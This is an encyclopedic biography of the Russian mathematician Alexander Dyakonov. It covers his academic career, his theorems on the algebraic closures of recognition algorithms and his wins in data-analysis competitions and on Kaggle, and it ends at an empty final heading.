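# Alexander Dyakonov: mathematician, Kaggle competitor and data-science teacher

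## Who is Alexander Dyakonov, and what posts has he held?

Alexander Gennadievich Dyakonov (Александр Геннадьевич Дьяконов, born 1979) is a Russian mathematician and data-science teacher. He trained at Moscow State University and taught there from 2003. He won several international data-analysis competitions and once ranked first on Kaggle, a website that hosts such competitions and ranks entrants. In May 2024 he was Academic Head of Data Science at Central University in Moscow. English translations of his papers often spell his surname D'yakonov.

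Dyakonov spent most of his documented academic career in the Department of Mathematical Methods of Forecasting (MMP) at Moscow State University's Faculty of Computational Mathematics and Cybernetics, usually known by its Russian initials, VMK (ВМК). The department covers more than forecasting. According to MSU's *Department of Mathematical Methods of Forecasting*, an undated page in English, it trains specialists in machine learning, data mining and image processing, for problems ranging from credit scoring and fraud detection to bioinformatics. Its students also get practical experience at research institutes, companies and financial organisations.

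The department is small, and its page lists thirteen staff members under the head, Yuri Zhuravlev. Zhuravlev founded the algebraic approach to pattern recognition, a theory of how to combine imperfect classifiers into one that makes no errors on a given set of objects. Dyakonov was Zhuravlev's student and later his colleague, and the department lists him as one of four people who run its research seminar on the theory.

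### Russian degrees, ranks and titles

Russia has two research degrees where most English-speaking countries have one. The Candidate of Sciences is roughly a PhD, normally earned with a thesis written during about three years of postgraduate study. The Doctor of Sciences is a higher doctorate that requires a second, larger thesis, usually written well into a career, and many established academics never take it. Both degrees include the name of a broad field. Dyakonov's are in "physical and mathematical sciences", which covers pure and applied mathematics as well as physics.

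University teaching posts have a separate ranking. Beginners are assistants (ассистент), who mostly run seminars and practical classes. The next rank is dotsent (доцент), roughly an associate professor, followed by professor.

In Russian biographies, "dotsent" and "professor" can each mean either a post or a title. A post is a job at a particular university, while a title is a state qualification that its holder keeps when changing employers. The Russian government's 2013 decree *О порядке присвоения ученых званий* sets the rules for conferring the titles. Someone can therefore work as a professor while holding the state title of dotsent, so two accurate records of the same person may give different ranks.

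"Professor of the Russian Academy of Sciences" is an honorary title, not a teaching post. The Academy (РАН in Russian) is the national body that elects leading scientists as its members. Its Presidium created the title by a resolution of 29 September 2015 (РАН, 2015). According to MSU Nanolab's *A. Fedyanin has become Professor of the RAS* (2016), a notice about the laboratory's own head, the title goes to Russian scientists with international recognition who are not members of the Academy and are mostly no older than 50. The Academy ruled out extra pay for the new professors, who were to do expert work, according to Татаренко (2016) in *53 доктора наук из Академгородка стали профессорами РАН*.

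### Student and postgraduate, 1996–2003

The fullest account of Dyakonov's early career is the short biography on the website of his faculty, VMK at Moscow State University (ВМК МГУ). He left a science and engineering school in Korolyov, near Moscow, in 1996 and graduated from VMK with distinction in 2001.

He was publishing well before he graduated. The earliest article listed in Math-Net.Ru's *Dyakonov, Alexander Gennadievich*, his entry in a database of Russian mathematics, dates from November 1999, when he was 20, and the second from July 2000. Both appeared in the Russian journal of computational mathematics and mathematical physics and deal with the efficient use of estimation algorithms, classifiers that score an object for each class by its similarity to objects already classified. These algorithms were a central subject of Zhuravlev's school, so Dyakonov had joined its line of research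 as an undergraduate.

In 2000 the Academy gave him its student gold medal for the best scientific work. The faculty biography gives the year but not the title of the winning work. The two articles are the obvious candidates, but it could equally have been a student essay or diploma project.

Dyakonov stayed at VMK as a postgraduate from 2001 to 2003 and became a Candidate of Sciences in 2003, after about two years instead of the usual three. Zhuravlev supervised his thesis, whose title translates as "Construction of Simple Normal Forms of the Characteristic Functions of Classes in Recognition Problems with Integer and Binary Information". It concerned short logical formulas for deciding whether an object described by whole numbers or yes-or-no answers belongs to a class. Four of his journal articles from 2001 to 2003 deal with such formulas, so the thesis probably drew on work he had already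 published.

### Assistant, dotsent and Doctor of Sciences, 2003–2010

The MMP department hired him as an assistant in 2003, the year he received his first degree, and promoted him to dotsent in 2007. From 2007 to 2009 he was also its scientific secretary. In a Russian department, a member of staff does this administrative job alongside teaching, typically keeping the minutes, research plans and annual reports in order. He also sat on VMK's Council of Young Scientists.

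During these years he moved from logical formulas to the algebra of classifiers. Math-Net.Ru has two of his articles on "algebra over estimation algorithms" from 2005 and more from 2007 and 2009. In 2008 the Academy gave him a second gold medal, this time in its competition for young scientists. He also began entering international data-analysis contests, placing third in one in 2005 and first in another in 2008.

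His Doctor of Sciences thesis came out of his algebraic work. Its title in English is "Algebraic Closures of a Generalised Model of Recognition Algorithms Based on the Calculation of Estimates". Loosely, an algebraic closure is everything one can build from a family of classifiers by adding, scaling and multiplying their scores. Math-Net.Ru lists the degree under discrete mathematics and mathematical cybernetics.

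Sources differ on the year he received the degree. VMK gives 2010 and Math-Net.Ru gives 2009. Both may be right, because a Russian doctorate at that time took effect only after a state commission had confirmed the decision of the board that heard the defence, and confirmation could take months. He may have defended in 2009 and been confirmed in 2010, but this is a guess. The safer year to cite is 2010, because it comes from the faculty where he worked. He was about thirty in either year, which is young for this degree.

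### When he became a professor

The faculty biography is headed "Professor of the MMP department", but its list of posts ends with "dotsent (from 2007)". Most likely somebody changed the heading and left the old text below it. The latest event in the text is Dyakonov's doctorate in 2010, the newest publication is from 2009, and the competition results stop at 2008, although he won two larger contests in 2011. If the text does date from about 2010, he was still a dotsent then.

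The department's English page already lists him as "Professor, Dr.Sc.", and the newest papers there are from 2014 and 2015. The promotion therefore probably happened between 2010 and about 2015. The later date is uncertain because a department can update its staff list without updating its list of papers.

Dyakonov's Math-Net.Ru entry, which has a 2024 copyright line, lists him as both "Associate professor" and "Professor of Russian Academy of Sciences". "Associate professor" may be out of date, or it may correctly refer to his state title, because he could have worked as a professor without applying for the matching title. Only the certificate or the university's personnel file could show which explanation is right.

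### The Academy's title and a second affiliation

The Academy's mathematicians chose their candidates for the honorary title on 7 December 2015, and the Presidium conferred it on 19 January 2016, when Dyakonov was 36. The resolution (РАН, 2016) lists 43 people put forward by the Division of Mathematical Sciences. Three of them, including Dyakonov, appear under Moscow State University, while most of the others worked at institutes of the Academy. The title was then less than four months old, and he was in the first group of mathematicians to receive it.

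In June 2016 the new professors in mathematics held a conference at the Steklov Institute in Moscow, where Dyakonov gave a talk on the algebraic approach to data analysis and its applications, *Алгебраический подход к анализу данных и его приложения* (Дьяконов, 2016). He gave his affiliations as VMK and the Dorodnicyn Computing Centre, which is part of the Academy's Federal Research Center "Computer Science and Control". The faculty biography doesn't mention the Computing Centre, perhaps because it was written before his connection with the Centre began.

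It is unclear what he did at the Computing Centre or for how long. Such double affiliations do not seem to have been unusual in the MMP department. Konstantin Vorontsov, who also worked there, received the Academy's title by the same resolution, and the Academy listed him at the Federal Research Center rather than the university. The slides show that Dyakonov had a connection with the Computing Centre in mid-2016, but they are not evidence that he held a paid job there or was leaving VMK.

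### Leaving Moscow State University

He was still a professor at Moscow State University's VMK faculty in 2018 or later. The faculty's undated programme for a course on applied problems of data analysis lists "professor" Dyakonov as its only author. It cites a state educational standard of 10 January 2018, so it must have been completed after that day.

By May 2024, Dyakonov's profile on the code-sharing site GitHub described him as "ex-professor MSU", so he left sometime within a span of more than six years. His publications do not narrow this down, because Math-Net.Ru lists one article of his from 2020 and three from 2023 but gives no employer for any of them. Even a listed employer would not be conclusive, since academics often go on publishing with former students after they change jobs.

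At least one online encyclopaedia still lists him as a professor at Moscow State. His own statement is better evidence, because he would know and has no obvious reason to deny holding a post at the country's best-known university. The faculty's page is weak evidence against his statement, and a poor guide to his promotion, because much of it appears to be about fifteen years old.

### Algomost

The profile also lists Dyakonov as "ex-director of science in Algomost". This line is the only evidence of his work at the company, and it doesn't describe the business or give his dates, his duties or how many people he directed.

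The "ex-" means he had left the company by May 2024. He may well have moved from the university into industry and then back to a university, but Russian academics commonly combine a university post with a company job. His work at Algomost could therefore have overlapped with the professorship, with the post at Central University, or with neither.

### Central University

In the same profile he gave his position as "Academic Head of Data Science at Central University". Central University (Центральный университет) is an autonomous non-profit organisation in Moscow. In January 2024 its rector, E. V. Ivashkevich, approved the university's *Академия Data Science* (2024), a data-science retraining programme of 3,312 academic hours spread over 2024–2026. Dyakonov headed data science there by May 2024, but that does not establish that he designed the programme, and he may have arrived after others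 had drawn it up.

The university has since grown, and in September 2026 it began teaching more than 2,000 students in the Central Telegraph, a landmark Moscow building that now houses its campus, according to CNews' *Центральный университет примет первые 2 тысячи студентов в «Центральном телеграфе»* (2026). Коммерсантъ's *Центральный университет разработал программу ИИ-образования для российских школ* (2026), a T-Bank announcement dated 26 October 2026, describes an artificial intelligence course for school pupils and a training scheme for their teachers. The university developed the materials with the bank's education platform and two schools.

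The announcement quotes Evgeny Ilyushin as the academic head of Central University's "Artificial Intelligence" direction (направление, a subject area or line of study). Dyakonov's title of academic head therefore apparently means that he is in charge of one subject area, not a faculty or the whole university.

Ilyushin's post does not show that Dyakonov had lost his. Artificial intelligence and data science overlap heavily, but a university can run them as separate directions with a head for each. It could also have merged or renamed them after 2024, with Dyakonov moving to another role or leaving. The latest evidence that he held the post dates from May 2024.

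## What did he prove in the algebraic theory of pattern recognition?

Almost all of Dyakonov's mathematics belongs to the algebraic approach, which Zhuravlev set out in 1977 and 1978. Dyakonov's best-known theorems determine how complicated a combination of faulty classifiers may have to be to make no errors.

### Zhuravlev's programme

The designer of a classifier starts with reference objects whose classes are known, such as patients with confirmed diagnoses, and checks the classifier on a further set, the control objects, whose classes are also known. Zhuravlev split every classifier into two steps. First, a recognition operator turns the data into a table of scores, with a row for each of the q control objects and a column for each of the l classes. Then a decision rule turns each score into 1 (the object belongs to the class) or 0 (it doesn't), typically by comparing it with a threshold.

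The split is useful because one can add score tables, multiply them by a constant, or multiply them together entry by entry. Adding and scaling alone produce the linear closure of a family of operators. Also allowing products of up to k operators produces the algebraic closure of degree k, and the full algebraic closure has no limit on k.

An algorithm is correct if it makes no errors on the control set. In *Construction of recognition algorithms correct for a given control sample* (1979), Isaev and Zhuravlev gave a numerical scheme for building a correct algorithm from estimation algorithms. Dyakonov mostly studied a stronger property, the correctness of a whole family of operators. In his 2016 talk at the Russian Academy of Sciences, he called a family correct if it can produce every q-by-l table of rational scores. Such a family contains an error-free algorithm whatever the true labels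 are.

Matrosov showed in *On the incompleteness of a model of algorithms for computing estimates* (1983) that the linear closure of estimation algorithms is not correct on all "regular" problems, so products are sometimes unavoidable. Regularity essentially means that the objects and the classes can be distinguished from the data. If two control objects compare identically with every reference object, every operator gives them the same scores and no algebra can separate them. Zhuravlev stated three regularity conditions in 1977. According to the slides, A. A. Dokukin (2001) gave the version that needs only two. The full algebraic closure is correct exactly when those two hold.

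### How an estimation algorithm scores an object

Estimation algorithms work by voting. They compare a control object with each reference object on chosen groups of features, called support sets, and count the groups on which the two are close. Dyakonov's general formula, in slightly simplified notation, is:

Γ(i, j) = Σ x(a, b, j) · w(t) · v(ω) · N(b, ω, t, i)

Γ(i, j) is the score of control object i for class j. The sum runs over all reference objects t, all support sets ω and both values of b (0 and 1). N(1, ω, t, i) is 1 if objects t and i are close on the features in ω and 0 otherwise, while N(0, ω, t, i) is the reverse. The index a is 1 if t belongs to class j and 0 otherwise. The weights w(t) and v(ω) set the importance of each reference object and support set, and x(a, b, j) determines whether each kind of vote counts for or against the class. For instance, a designer might reward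 similarity to members of the class and penalise similarity to outsiders.

The formula is simple but can be slow to compute, because twenty features have more than a million possible support sets. When the support sets are all the groups of one size and carry equal weight, a program can take a shortcut and just count the matching features. For example, two objects that agree on 8 of 20 features agree on exactly 56 of the 15,504 five-feature groups. Dyakonov's first article, *Efficient formulas for computing estimates for recognition algorithms* (1999), was about formulas for arbitrary systems of support sets, where this shortcut does not generally work. His 2000 article was about choosing the system so that the algorithm runs efficiently.

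### Short logical formulas, 2001–2004

His Candidate thesis described classes by logical formulas instead of scores. A disjunctive normal form is a list of alternatives joined by "or", each made of conditions joined by "and". For example, if objects have two yes-or-no features, x and y, and belong to a class when exactly one answer is yes, the formula is "(x and not y) or (not x and y)". A short formula is quick to evaluate and easy to read, but finding the shortest one is hard in general.

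Dyakonov's supervisor, Zhuravlev, had worked on this subject as a student. According to a biography from the Siberian branch of the Russian Academy of Sciences, his first serious research, in 1953, was on minimising Boolean (true-or-false) functions that are defined only for some inputs.

Dyakonov concentrated on functions with few zeros, which are false for only a handful of inputs. They arise in recognition because the known outsiders to a class are few compared with all the possible combinations of answers. One can write a clause to exclude each outsider, then multiply the clauses out as in school algebra. In the two-feature example, "x or y" excludes the object with two noes, and "not x or not y" excludes the object with two yeses. Multiplying these clauses out gives the formula above.

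The difficulty is that the number of terms grows quickly. With 20 features and 10 outsiders, direct multiplication produces about ten trillion terms before any simplification. *Construction of disjunctive normal forms by consecutive multiplication* (2003) evidently deals with this problem. In *Test approach to the implementation of Boolean functions with few zeros* (2002), he used tests, which in this school are sets of features sufficient to tell the relevant objects apart. *Construction of disjunctive normal forms in algorithms of pattern recognition* (2002) connected the logical work to classification, and an article on codings followed in 2004.

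### A worked example: the corners of a square

The same two-feature class shows why the algebra needs products. The example below is invented, although Dyakonov used the same distance matrix in his 2016 slides.

The four possible objects are the corners (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) of a unit square, labelled 0, 1, 1 and 0 respectively. The corners serve as both reference and control objects, each feature is its own support set, and we count differences. The score of one corner against another is then the number of features on which they differ. This is their l1 distance, also called city-block distance because it is the length of a route along the streets of a grid.

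| | (0,0) | (0,1) | (1,0) | (1,1) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| (0,0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (0,1) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| (1,1) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each column holds the scores from one operator. Multiplying the matrix by (1, −1, −1, 1) gives zero in every row; for example, the top row gives 0 − 1 − 1 + 2 = 0. The matrix is therefore singular, so its columns are not independent and their combinations cannot produce every set of four scores. Because the matrix is symmetric, the same relation holds down each column. Any linear combination of the columns, with entries v1, v2, v3 and v4, therefore satisfies v1 + v4 = v2 + v3.

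No threshold can turn such scores into the right labels, because the two middle scores would have to be above it and the two outer ones at or below it. That would make v2 + v3 greater than v1 + v4, but the two sums are equal.

Multiplying the first column, d = (0, 1, 1, 2), entrywise by itself removes the obstacle. The product d∘d is (0, 1, 1, 4), so 2d − d∘d = (0, 1, 1, 0), which matches the labels.

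A larger support set would also have worked, because if the algorithm compares both features at once, each corner is close only to itself, and adding and scaling are enough. The two methods are closely related, since multiplying a vote for "agrees on x" by a vote for "agrees on y" gives a vote for "agrees on both".

### The minimal degree of a correct algorithm

In *Algebra over estimation algorithms* (2005) Dyakonov obtained a bound on the degree of a correct algorithm that nobody can improve in the general case. In the РАН slides he put the exact general bound at

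k = ⌊log₂ q⌋ + ⌊log₂ l⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. If the full algebraic closure is correct, the closure of degree k is already correct. He also proved that there are regular problems in which every lower degree fails. For 1,000 control objects and 10 classes, the bound is 9 + 3 = 12. For the square, with four objects and one column of labels, it is 2.

Earlier bounds were weaker. T. V. Plokhonina's 1987 bound was the number of reference objects, which can run into the thousands. K. V. Rudakov lowered it to log₂(ql) in 1989, or about 13.3 in the example with 1,000 objects. Dyakonov improved on Rudakov's bound by less than two in every case, so his main advance was proving that no better general bound exists. Particular problems can still need a lower degree, and *A method for constructing a recognition algorithm in algebra* (Romanov, 2007) proposes a way to build an algorithm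 in the extension of least degree.

Dyakonov also simplified the polynomials. Zhuravlev's 1977 polynomials raised different operators to different powers. Dyakonov constructed a fixed set of q × l operators and showed that linear combinations of their k-th powers give the entire closure of degree k. One can then test whether that closure is correct with ordinary linear algebra, by computing the q × l score tables and checking whether they are independent. In the square, the entrywise squares of the four columns, with weights −1/6, 1/3, 1/3 and −1/6, add up to the labels.

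### City-block distances

In *Metrics of algebraic closures in pattern recognition problems with two nonoverlapping classes* (2008), Dyakonov showed that when no object can belong to both of two classes, a metric (a measure of distance between objects) describes the score matrices. Raising the permitted degree transforms the metric in a particular way. He also proved that a polynomial of a special form gives a correct algorithm of minimal degree, and found a simple test for whether a given classification is attainable.

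This raised the purely mathematical question of when a matrix of l1 distances is singular. Isaac Schoenberg's results from the 1930s show that, for distinct points, a matrix of l_p distances is never singular when p is greater than 1 and at most 2. That range includes ordinary straight-line distance (p = 2) but not city-block distance (p = 1). In the square, straight-line distance changes the 2 in the top row to √2, so the sum that was zero becomes √2 − 2.

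Dyakonov gave necessary and sufficient conditions for the l1 case in *Criteria for the singularity of a pairwise l1-distance matrix and their generalizations* (2012). By one criterion in his slides, a set of points is singular exactly when there are fixed weights, not all zero, for which the weighted sum of the distances from every point in space to the set's points is zero. The corners of the unit square meet this criterion because, from anywhere in the plane, the distances to (0,0) and (1,1) have the same total as the distances to (0,1) and (1,0). Adding more reference objects anywhere in the plane therefore would not have made the linear model work.

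He extended the idea to products. A set of points is k-singular if polynomials of degree up to k over the columns cannot produce every set of scores. This happens exactly when some function on the points is not a sum of functions of k variables each. "Exactly one yes" is such a function for k = 1, since no f(x) + g(y) equals it. For k = 2, an example is the function on the corners of a cube that depends on whether the number of yeses is odd. A cube has eight corners, and log₂ 8 = 3, so this family of examples shows why a logarithm appears in the minimal degree.

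Karpovich (2010) studied the same concept in *Criteria of the k-singularity and division of 1-singular systems*. The question also matters in interpolation, where a non-singular distance matrix means that a weighted sum of distances can match any values prescribed at the given points.

### Equivalence systems and the doctoral thesis

The classical model describes objects by their features. In *Theory of equivalence systems for the description of algebraic closures* (2010), Dyakonov started instead from similarity functions on pairs of objects, so the objects can be anything that can be compared, such as texts or signals. This generalised model was the subject of his Doctor of Sciences thesis. According to the abstract of *Algebraic closures of a generalized model of estimation algorithms* (2008), the model's algebraic closures have the same description as the classical ones. Much of the existing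 theory could therefore carry over.

In mathematics, an equivalence sorts objects into groups whose members count as the same. In the square, the feature x sorts the corners into two pairs, and y sorts them into two different pairs. Applying both at once, which is called conjunction, puts each corner in its own group. This is the product of operators again, described by which objects remain indistinguishable. In *Theory of equivalence systems for describing algebraic closures* (2011), Dyakonov used matrices and metrics to describe conjunctions efficiently, and from them derived families of correct polynomials.

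### Other operations and decision rules

Operations other than multiplication can also lead outside the linear closure. Dyakonov examined division and normalisation, which rescales scores, for instance to a fixed interval, in articles of 2007 and 2009, both listed by Math-Net.Ru. The slides contain a broad theorem on constructions that take linear combinations of operators, apply a continuous non-polynomial function to each score, and take linear combinations again. Such a construction, which has the same structure as a neural network with one hidden layer, is correct exactly when the full algebraic closure is. In the square, the absolute value is enough, since 1 − |d − 1| = (0, 1, 1, 0).

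Another option is to keep the scores and change the decision rule. The column d = (0, 1, 1, 2) already gives the right labels if the rule assigns 1 to scores between 0.5 and 1.5. An ordinary threshold fails because it is monotone, meaning that a higher score can never turn a 1 into a 0. Dyakonov wrote about monotone rules in 2005 and returned to the choice of rule in *Completeness criteria for a linear model of classification algorithms* (2020), written with A. M. Golovina of Bauman Moscow State Technical University. For scores that come from linear regressions, they asked when special decision rules can yield every classification of a fixed set of objects even though the model cannot produce every score table. According to his slides, though, this weaker requirement is in most cases equivalent to requiring every score table.

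### Zero errors and new data

All these theorems concern control objects whose classes the designer already knows. Users need a classifier for unlabelled objects, and a perfect result on the control set doesn't guarantee accuracy on those. Dyakonov's strong definition of correctness makes this problem worse, because a correct family can reproduce any labelling of the control set, even a random one. It would therefore reach zero errors even if the features had nothing to do with the classes. In the square example, the algorithm that compares both features at once has only memorised the four corners.

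Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis measured the capacity of a family of classifiers by the largest number of objects that the family can label in every possible way. If the capacity is too large for the available data, a classifier may overfit, meaning that it learns accidental features of its examples. Zhuravlev's school took up this problem early. In *Correct algebras of bounded capacity on the set of algorithms* (1981), Matrosov sought to limit capacity while keeping correctness, and he returned to the subject in *Capacity of algebraic extensions of a model of estimate-computing algorithms* (1984).

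Dyakonov's minimal degree fits this reply because it makes polynomials of higher degree unnecessary, but it is only a partial answer. A family that is correct in his sense can label all q control objects in every possible way, so its capacity is at least q. The usual statistical guarantees require many more than q examples, so evidence of accuracy has to come from data other than the control objects.

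Later work in the school moved in that direction. In 2014 Oleg Ignatiev, a VMK postgraduate, presented correct combinations of estimation algorithms tuned by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the data for testing. Ablameyko, Biryukov and colleagues, including Zhuravlev and Dyakonov, compared methods in which several algorithms classify an object independently and a "corrector" merges their answers (*Practical algorithms for algebraic and logical correction in precedent-based recognition problems*, 2014). Some of the school's practical methods gave up exact correctness and fitted a short second-degree polynomial by least squares, allowing a few errors on known objects for the sake of stability.

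Talks at the Academy's 2016 conference addressed both concerns. Konstantin Vorontsov, who had himself published *Optimization methods for linear and monotone correction in the algebraic approach* (2000), devoted much of his talk to overfitting and the theory of generalisation. Dyakonov's slides were mostly about correctness. He introduced his field with practical tasks such as spam filtering and fault detection, went through the theorems, and then showed a table of five data-analysis competitions from 2008 to 2014. The tasks, which ranged from classifying signals to predicting supermarket visits, are the kind the theory is meant for. But he did not link any competition to a particular theorem, so the table does not show that he won with correct polynomials.

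## What did he win, and what does "first on Kaggle" mean?

A prediction contest tests entrants on answers they have not seen, unlike the control sets in Dyakonov's theorems. Between 2008 and 2014, he won contests in classifying signals, recommending lectures and sorting press articles. He ranked first on Kaggle at some point before mid-June 2015.

| Year | Contest | Task | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
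| 2005 | BCI Competition III | Classify brain signals | Shared 3rd |
| 2008 | Ford Classification Challenge | Classify engine noise | 1st |
| 2008 | NN5 | Forecast cash withdrawals | 2nd and 3rd |
| 2011 | ECML PKDD Discovery Challenge | Recommend video lectures | 1st in both tasks |
| 2011 | dunnhumby's Shopper Challenge | Predict supermarket visits | Probably 1st |
| 2012 | JRS 2012 | Assign topics to biomedical papers | 3rd |
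| 2014 | WISE 2014 | Assign topics to Greek press articles | 1st |

### How a prediction contest works

The organisers split their data into a training part and a test part. Entrants receive the training part with its answers and predict the hidden answers for the test part. The organisers score each entry by a measure they announced in advance. BCI Competition III, a contest for researchers who connect brains to computers, worked this way.

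Many contests also run a public leaderboard, which scores entries on one portion of the test data while the contest is open. The rest of the test data decides the final places. An entrant who submits many variations and keeps whichever scores best risks overfitting to the public portion. Similarly, if 100 people each guess 100 coin tosses, the luckiest will probably get a little over 60 right, but that person can expect to get only 50 of the next 100 right.

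### Signals and time series, 2005–2008

Dyakonov's 2005 contest used electrical recordings from the brain of a patient who was imagining movements. Entrants trained a classifier on one day's recordings and applied it to another day's. This is hard because, as BCI Competition III's *Data set I* explains, the patient's motivation or tiredness may have changed between the two days.

Entries were scored on accuracy, and guessing would have scored 50%. Among 27 submissions, a team from Tsinghua University won with 91% and the runner-up had 87%. Dyakonov shared third place at 86% with at least three other entrants, according to the results list of BCI Competition III. The organisers warned on the contest's website against taking the results too seriously or treating them as an objective ranking of quality.

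The source for his 2008 places is the ВМК МГУ faculty biography, which gives no scores. Dyakonov came first in the Ford contest, where entrants had to decide for each case, from 500 measurements of engine noise, whether part of a car had a particular symptom.

The biography describes NN5 as a contest in forecasting financial time series. The series were daily withdrawals from 111 cash machines in England, and entrants forecast the next 56 days. The organisers ranked entrants by average percentage error. Dyakonov probably has two places, second and third, because NN5 had separate rankings for all 111 series and for a smaller set of 11.

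### Recommending lectures, 2011

His best-documented win is the 2011 Discovery Challenge of ECML PKDD, a European machine-learning conference. *Proceedings of the ECML PKDD 2011 Workshop on Discovery Challenge* (Šmuc, Antulov-Fantulin and Morzy, 2011) contains both the organisers' account and Dyakonov's own. The contest ran on TunedIT, not Kaggle, so it did not count towards his Kaggle rank. Of the 303 registered teams, 62 competed in the first task and 22 in the second. The data came from VideoLectures.Net, a free library of academic talks.

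The first task was to recommend 30 newly published lectures to somebody who had watched one older lecture. Entrants had descriptions of the new lectures but no viewing figures. The correct list contained the new lectures that viewers of the older one had watched most often. The score was the overlap between the recommended and correct lists, averaged over several list lengths.

Dyakonov compared lectures by category, author, language, words in the title, and words in all the available text. He compared each new lecture with the original older lecture and with other older lectures that the same people had watched. For example, if viewers of a talk on neural networks often watched talks on statistics, a new statistics talk would score higher. Using only the other lectures gave 26.02%, and including the original one raised this to 29.06%.

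He then added the five similarities, with weights tuned by computer, and took square roots within the sum, which improved the result slightly. Finally, he raised the scores of new lectures by up to 7%, depending on how long they had been online. He chose 7% because it scored best in uploads to the contest website, at 37.28%. His final result was 35.857%, enough to win. Most teams in this task also did worse on the final test than on the leaderboard, which the organisers thought might be a sign of overfitting.

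In the second task, entrants recommended ten lectures to somebody who had watched three. None of the test trios appeared in the training data, so Dyakonov broke each one into its three pairs. For each pair, he totaled how often people had watched each lecture after any trio containing that pair. He then multiplied each lecture's three totals together, so a lecture scored highly only if it was popular after all three pairs.

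This multiplication scored 49%, against 47% for taking the smallest of the three totals. But a single zero could eliminate a good lecture. Adding a small constant before multiplying raised the score to 57%, and various rescalings helped bring the final result to 62.415%. He found one rescaling by exhaustive search and admitted that it was hard to explain. It added only one or two percentage points, but gains of that size mattered in a contest.

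Dyakonov called this way of working LENKOR. In *Algorithms for a recommender system* (2012), he wrote that it was based on ideas from the algebraic approach, first choosing a space of score vectors and then writing an algebraic expression over them. The connection is loose. LENKOR and the algebraic approach both multiply scores entry by entry, but Dyakonov chose his contest formulas by trying them out rather than deriving them from his theorems.

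### Blending simple algorithms, 2012

The connection is easier to see in the next contest, which was part of a symposium on rough sets, a branch of data analysis. Entrants assigned topics, sometimes several, to each biomedical research paper. KDnuggets' *JRS 2012 Contest* (2012) announced 20,000 papers with 25,640 numerical features each, and $1,500 in prizes. Blaz's *Orange team wins JRS 2012 Data Mining Competition* (2012) reports that half of the papers came with their topics and the other half formed the test set.

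The organisers scored each paper by F1, which balances precision (P) and recall (R). Precision is the share of assigned topics that are right, and recall is the share of right topics that the program assigns. The formula is F1 = 2PR/(P + R). If a paper has two topics and a program assigns those two plus a wrong one, P is 2/3, R is 1 and F1 is 0.8.

dblp's *Alexander D'yakonov*, his entry in a computer-science bibliography, lists his article on the contest as "A Blending of Simple Algorithms for Topical Classification". He combined four standard algorithms:

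- A linear classifier, which gives every feature a weight for each topic and adds up the weighted features.
- A k-nearest-neighbours classifier, which finds the most similar papers in the training data and looks at their topics.
- Two support vector machines, which look for the boundary that separates papers on a topic from the rest by the widest margin.

Dyakonov blended the four algorithms' score matrices into one, and a decision rule can then select the topics from it. This fits Zhuravlev's two-step scheme, and the article cites Zhuravlev's papers of 1977 and 1978.

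Blending helps when the algorithms make different mistakes. Suppose one algorithm scores the right topic 0.9 and a wrong one 0.3, while another scores them 0.4 and 0.5. The second algorithm ranks the wrong topic higher, but the right topic has the higher average, 0.65 against 0.4. Dyakonov reported that his blend did significantly better than any single algorithm in it.

He finished third of 126 participants, behind a winning team from the University of Ljubljana. According to Aristotle University of Thessaloniki's *Distinction at the competition JRS 2012*, the ninth-placed entry was only 3% below the winner, so Dyakonov was at most 3% behind.

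### Sorting Greek press articles, 2014

The WISE 2014 challenge, which ran on Kaggle, was a similar task with messier data. The organisers had scanned Greek newspapers and magazines and converted the images to text with software, which introduced errors. There were 99,780 articles and 203 possible labels, from particular people and companies to broad subjects such as the economy. Entrants trained their models on the earliest 64,857 articles and were scored by average F1 on the later ones. Dyakonov came first of 121 teams. He and the other leading entrants described their methods in a paper written with the organisers, *WISE 2014 Challenge* (Tsoumakas, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2014).

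Dyakonov used ten classifiers from three standard families. In early trials, a nearest-neighbours classifier using 50 neighbours scored about 0.68, a ridge regression 0.76 and a logistic regression 0.78. Both regressions are linear methods that discourage large weights. He combined the ten classifiers by stacking, in which a further model learns how much each classifier should count. He trained the classifiers on the first 50,000 articles, used them to predict the labels of the remaining 14,857, and fitted another ridge regression to those predictions.

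He also compared four decision rules and chose one that accepts a label if its score is at least 55% of the article's highest score. With scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, for instance, the cut-off is 0.44, so the article gets the first two labels. An article whose scores are all low still gets at least one label, which a fixed threshold would not guarantee.

The runner-up team built more than 200 classifiers and used about 50 of them. Tsoumakas and colleagues took Dyakonov's win as some evidence for trying simple solutions first. They also thought overfitting had probably decided the final order. The top two teams were well behind on the public leaderboard, but they had made only 26 and 21 submissions, compared with 52 and 72 for the third- and fourth-placed teams. The top two had also tested their methods on the latest training articles, which were closest in time to the real test.

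### Kaggle's ranking and the missing date

Kaggle's overall ranking combined results from many contests. Under the formula in use until 2015, an entrant's points from one contest were:

(100,000 / m) × r^(−0.75) × log₁₀ n × (1 − t/2)

Here m is the number of people in the team, r its final place, n the number of teams, and t the years since the contest ended, up to two. Someone who competed alone and finished first among 100 teams would start with 200,000 points and have 100,000 left a year later. Second place would start at about 119,000. The top rank therefore went to whoever had the best recent record. The formula favoured people who competed often and alone, and a leader who stopped entering would lose the top rank.

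Dyakonov calls himself "ex-top-1 Kaggle" on GitHub. Alexander Guschin, who had learned from Dyakonov's course, supports this in Kaggle's *Otto Product Classification Winner's Interview*, where he said that Dyakonov "once was Top-1". A blogger reposted the interview on 13 June 2015, so Dyakonov had reached the top rank by then. Guschin may only have been repeating what he heard on the course, but Kaggle published the interview and was well placed to notice a mistake.

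Dunnhumby's Shopper Challenge may help date Dyakonov's first-place ranking. This 2011 Kaggle contest gave entrants a year of supermarket visits by 100,000 customers and asked them to predict when each would next visit and how much they would spend, according to KDnuggets' *Dunnhumby's Shopper Challenge* (2011). Dyakonov included the supermarket task in the table of competitions in his 2016 slides, and it was apparently his second win of 2011, though Kaggle's final standings would be better evidence of his place. Because points faded over two years, a win in 2011 would have helped him most in late 2011 and 2012, so 2012 is a reasonable guess for when he ranked first, though still a guess.

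The significance of ranking first also depends on how many people were on Kaggle. datasciblog's *Profiling Top Kagglers* (2016) reports that the site had 465,000 data scientists when Marios Michailidis became number one, up from nearly 300,000 when he was second. Dyakonov ranked first earlier, when the site presumably had fewer members.

### What contest results measure

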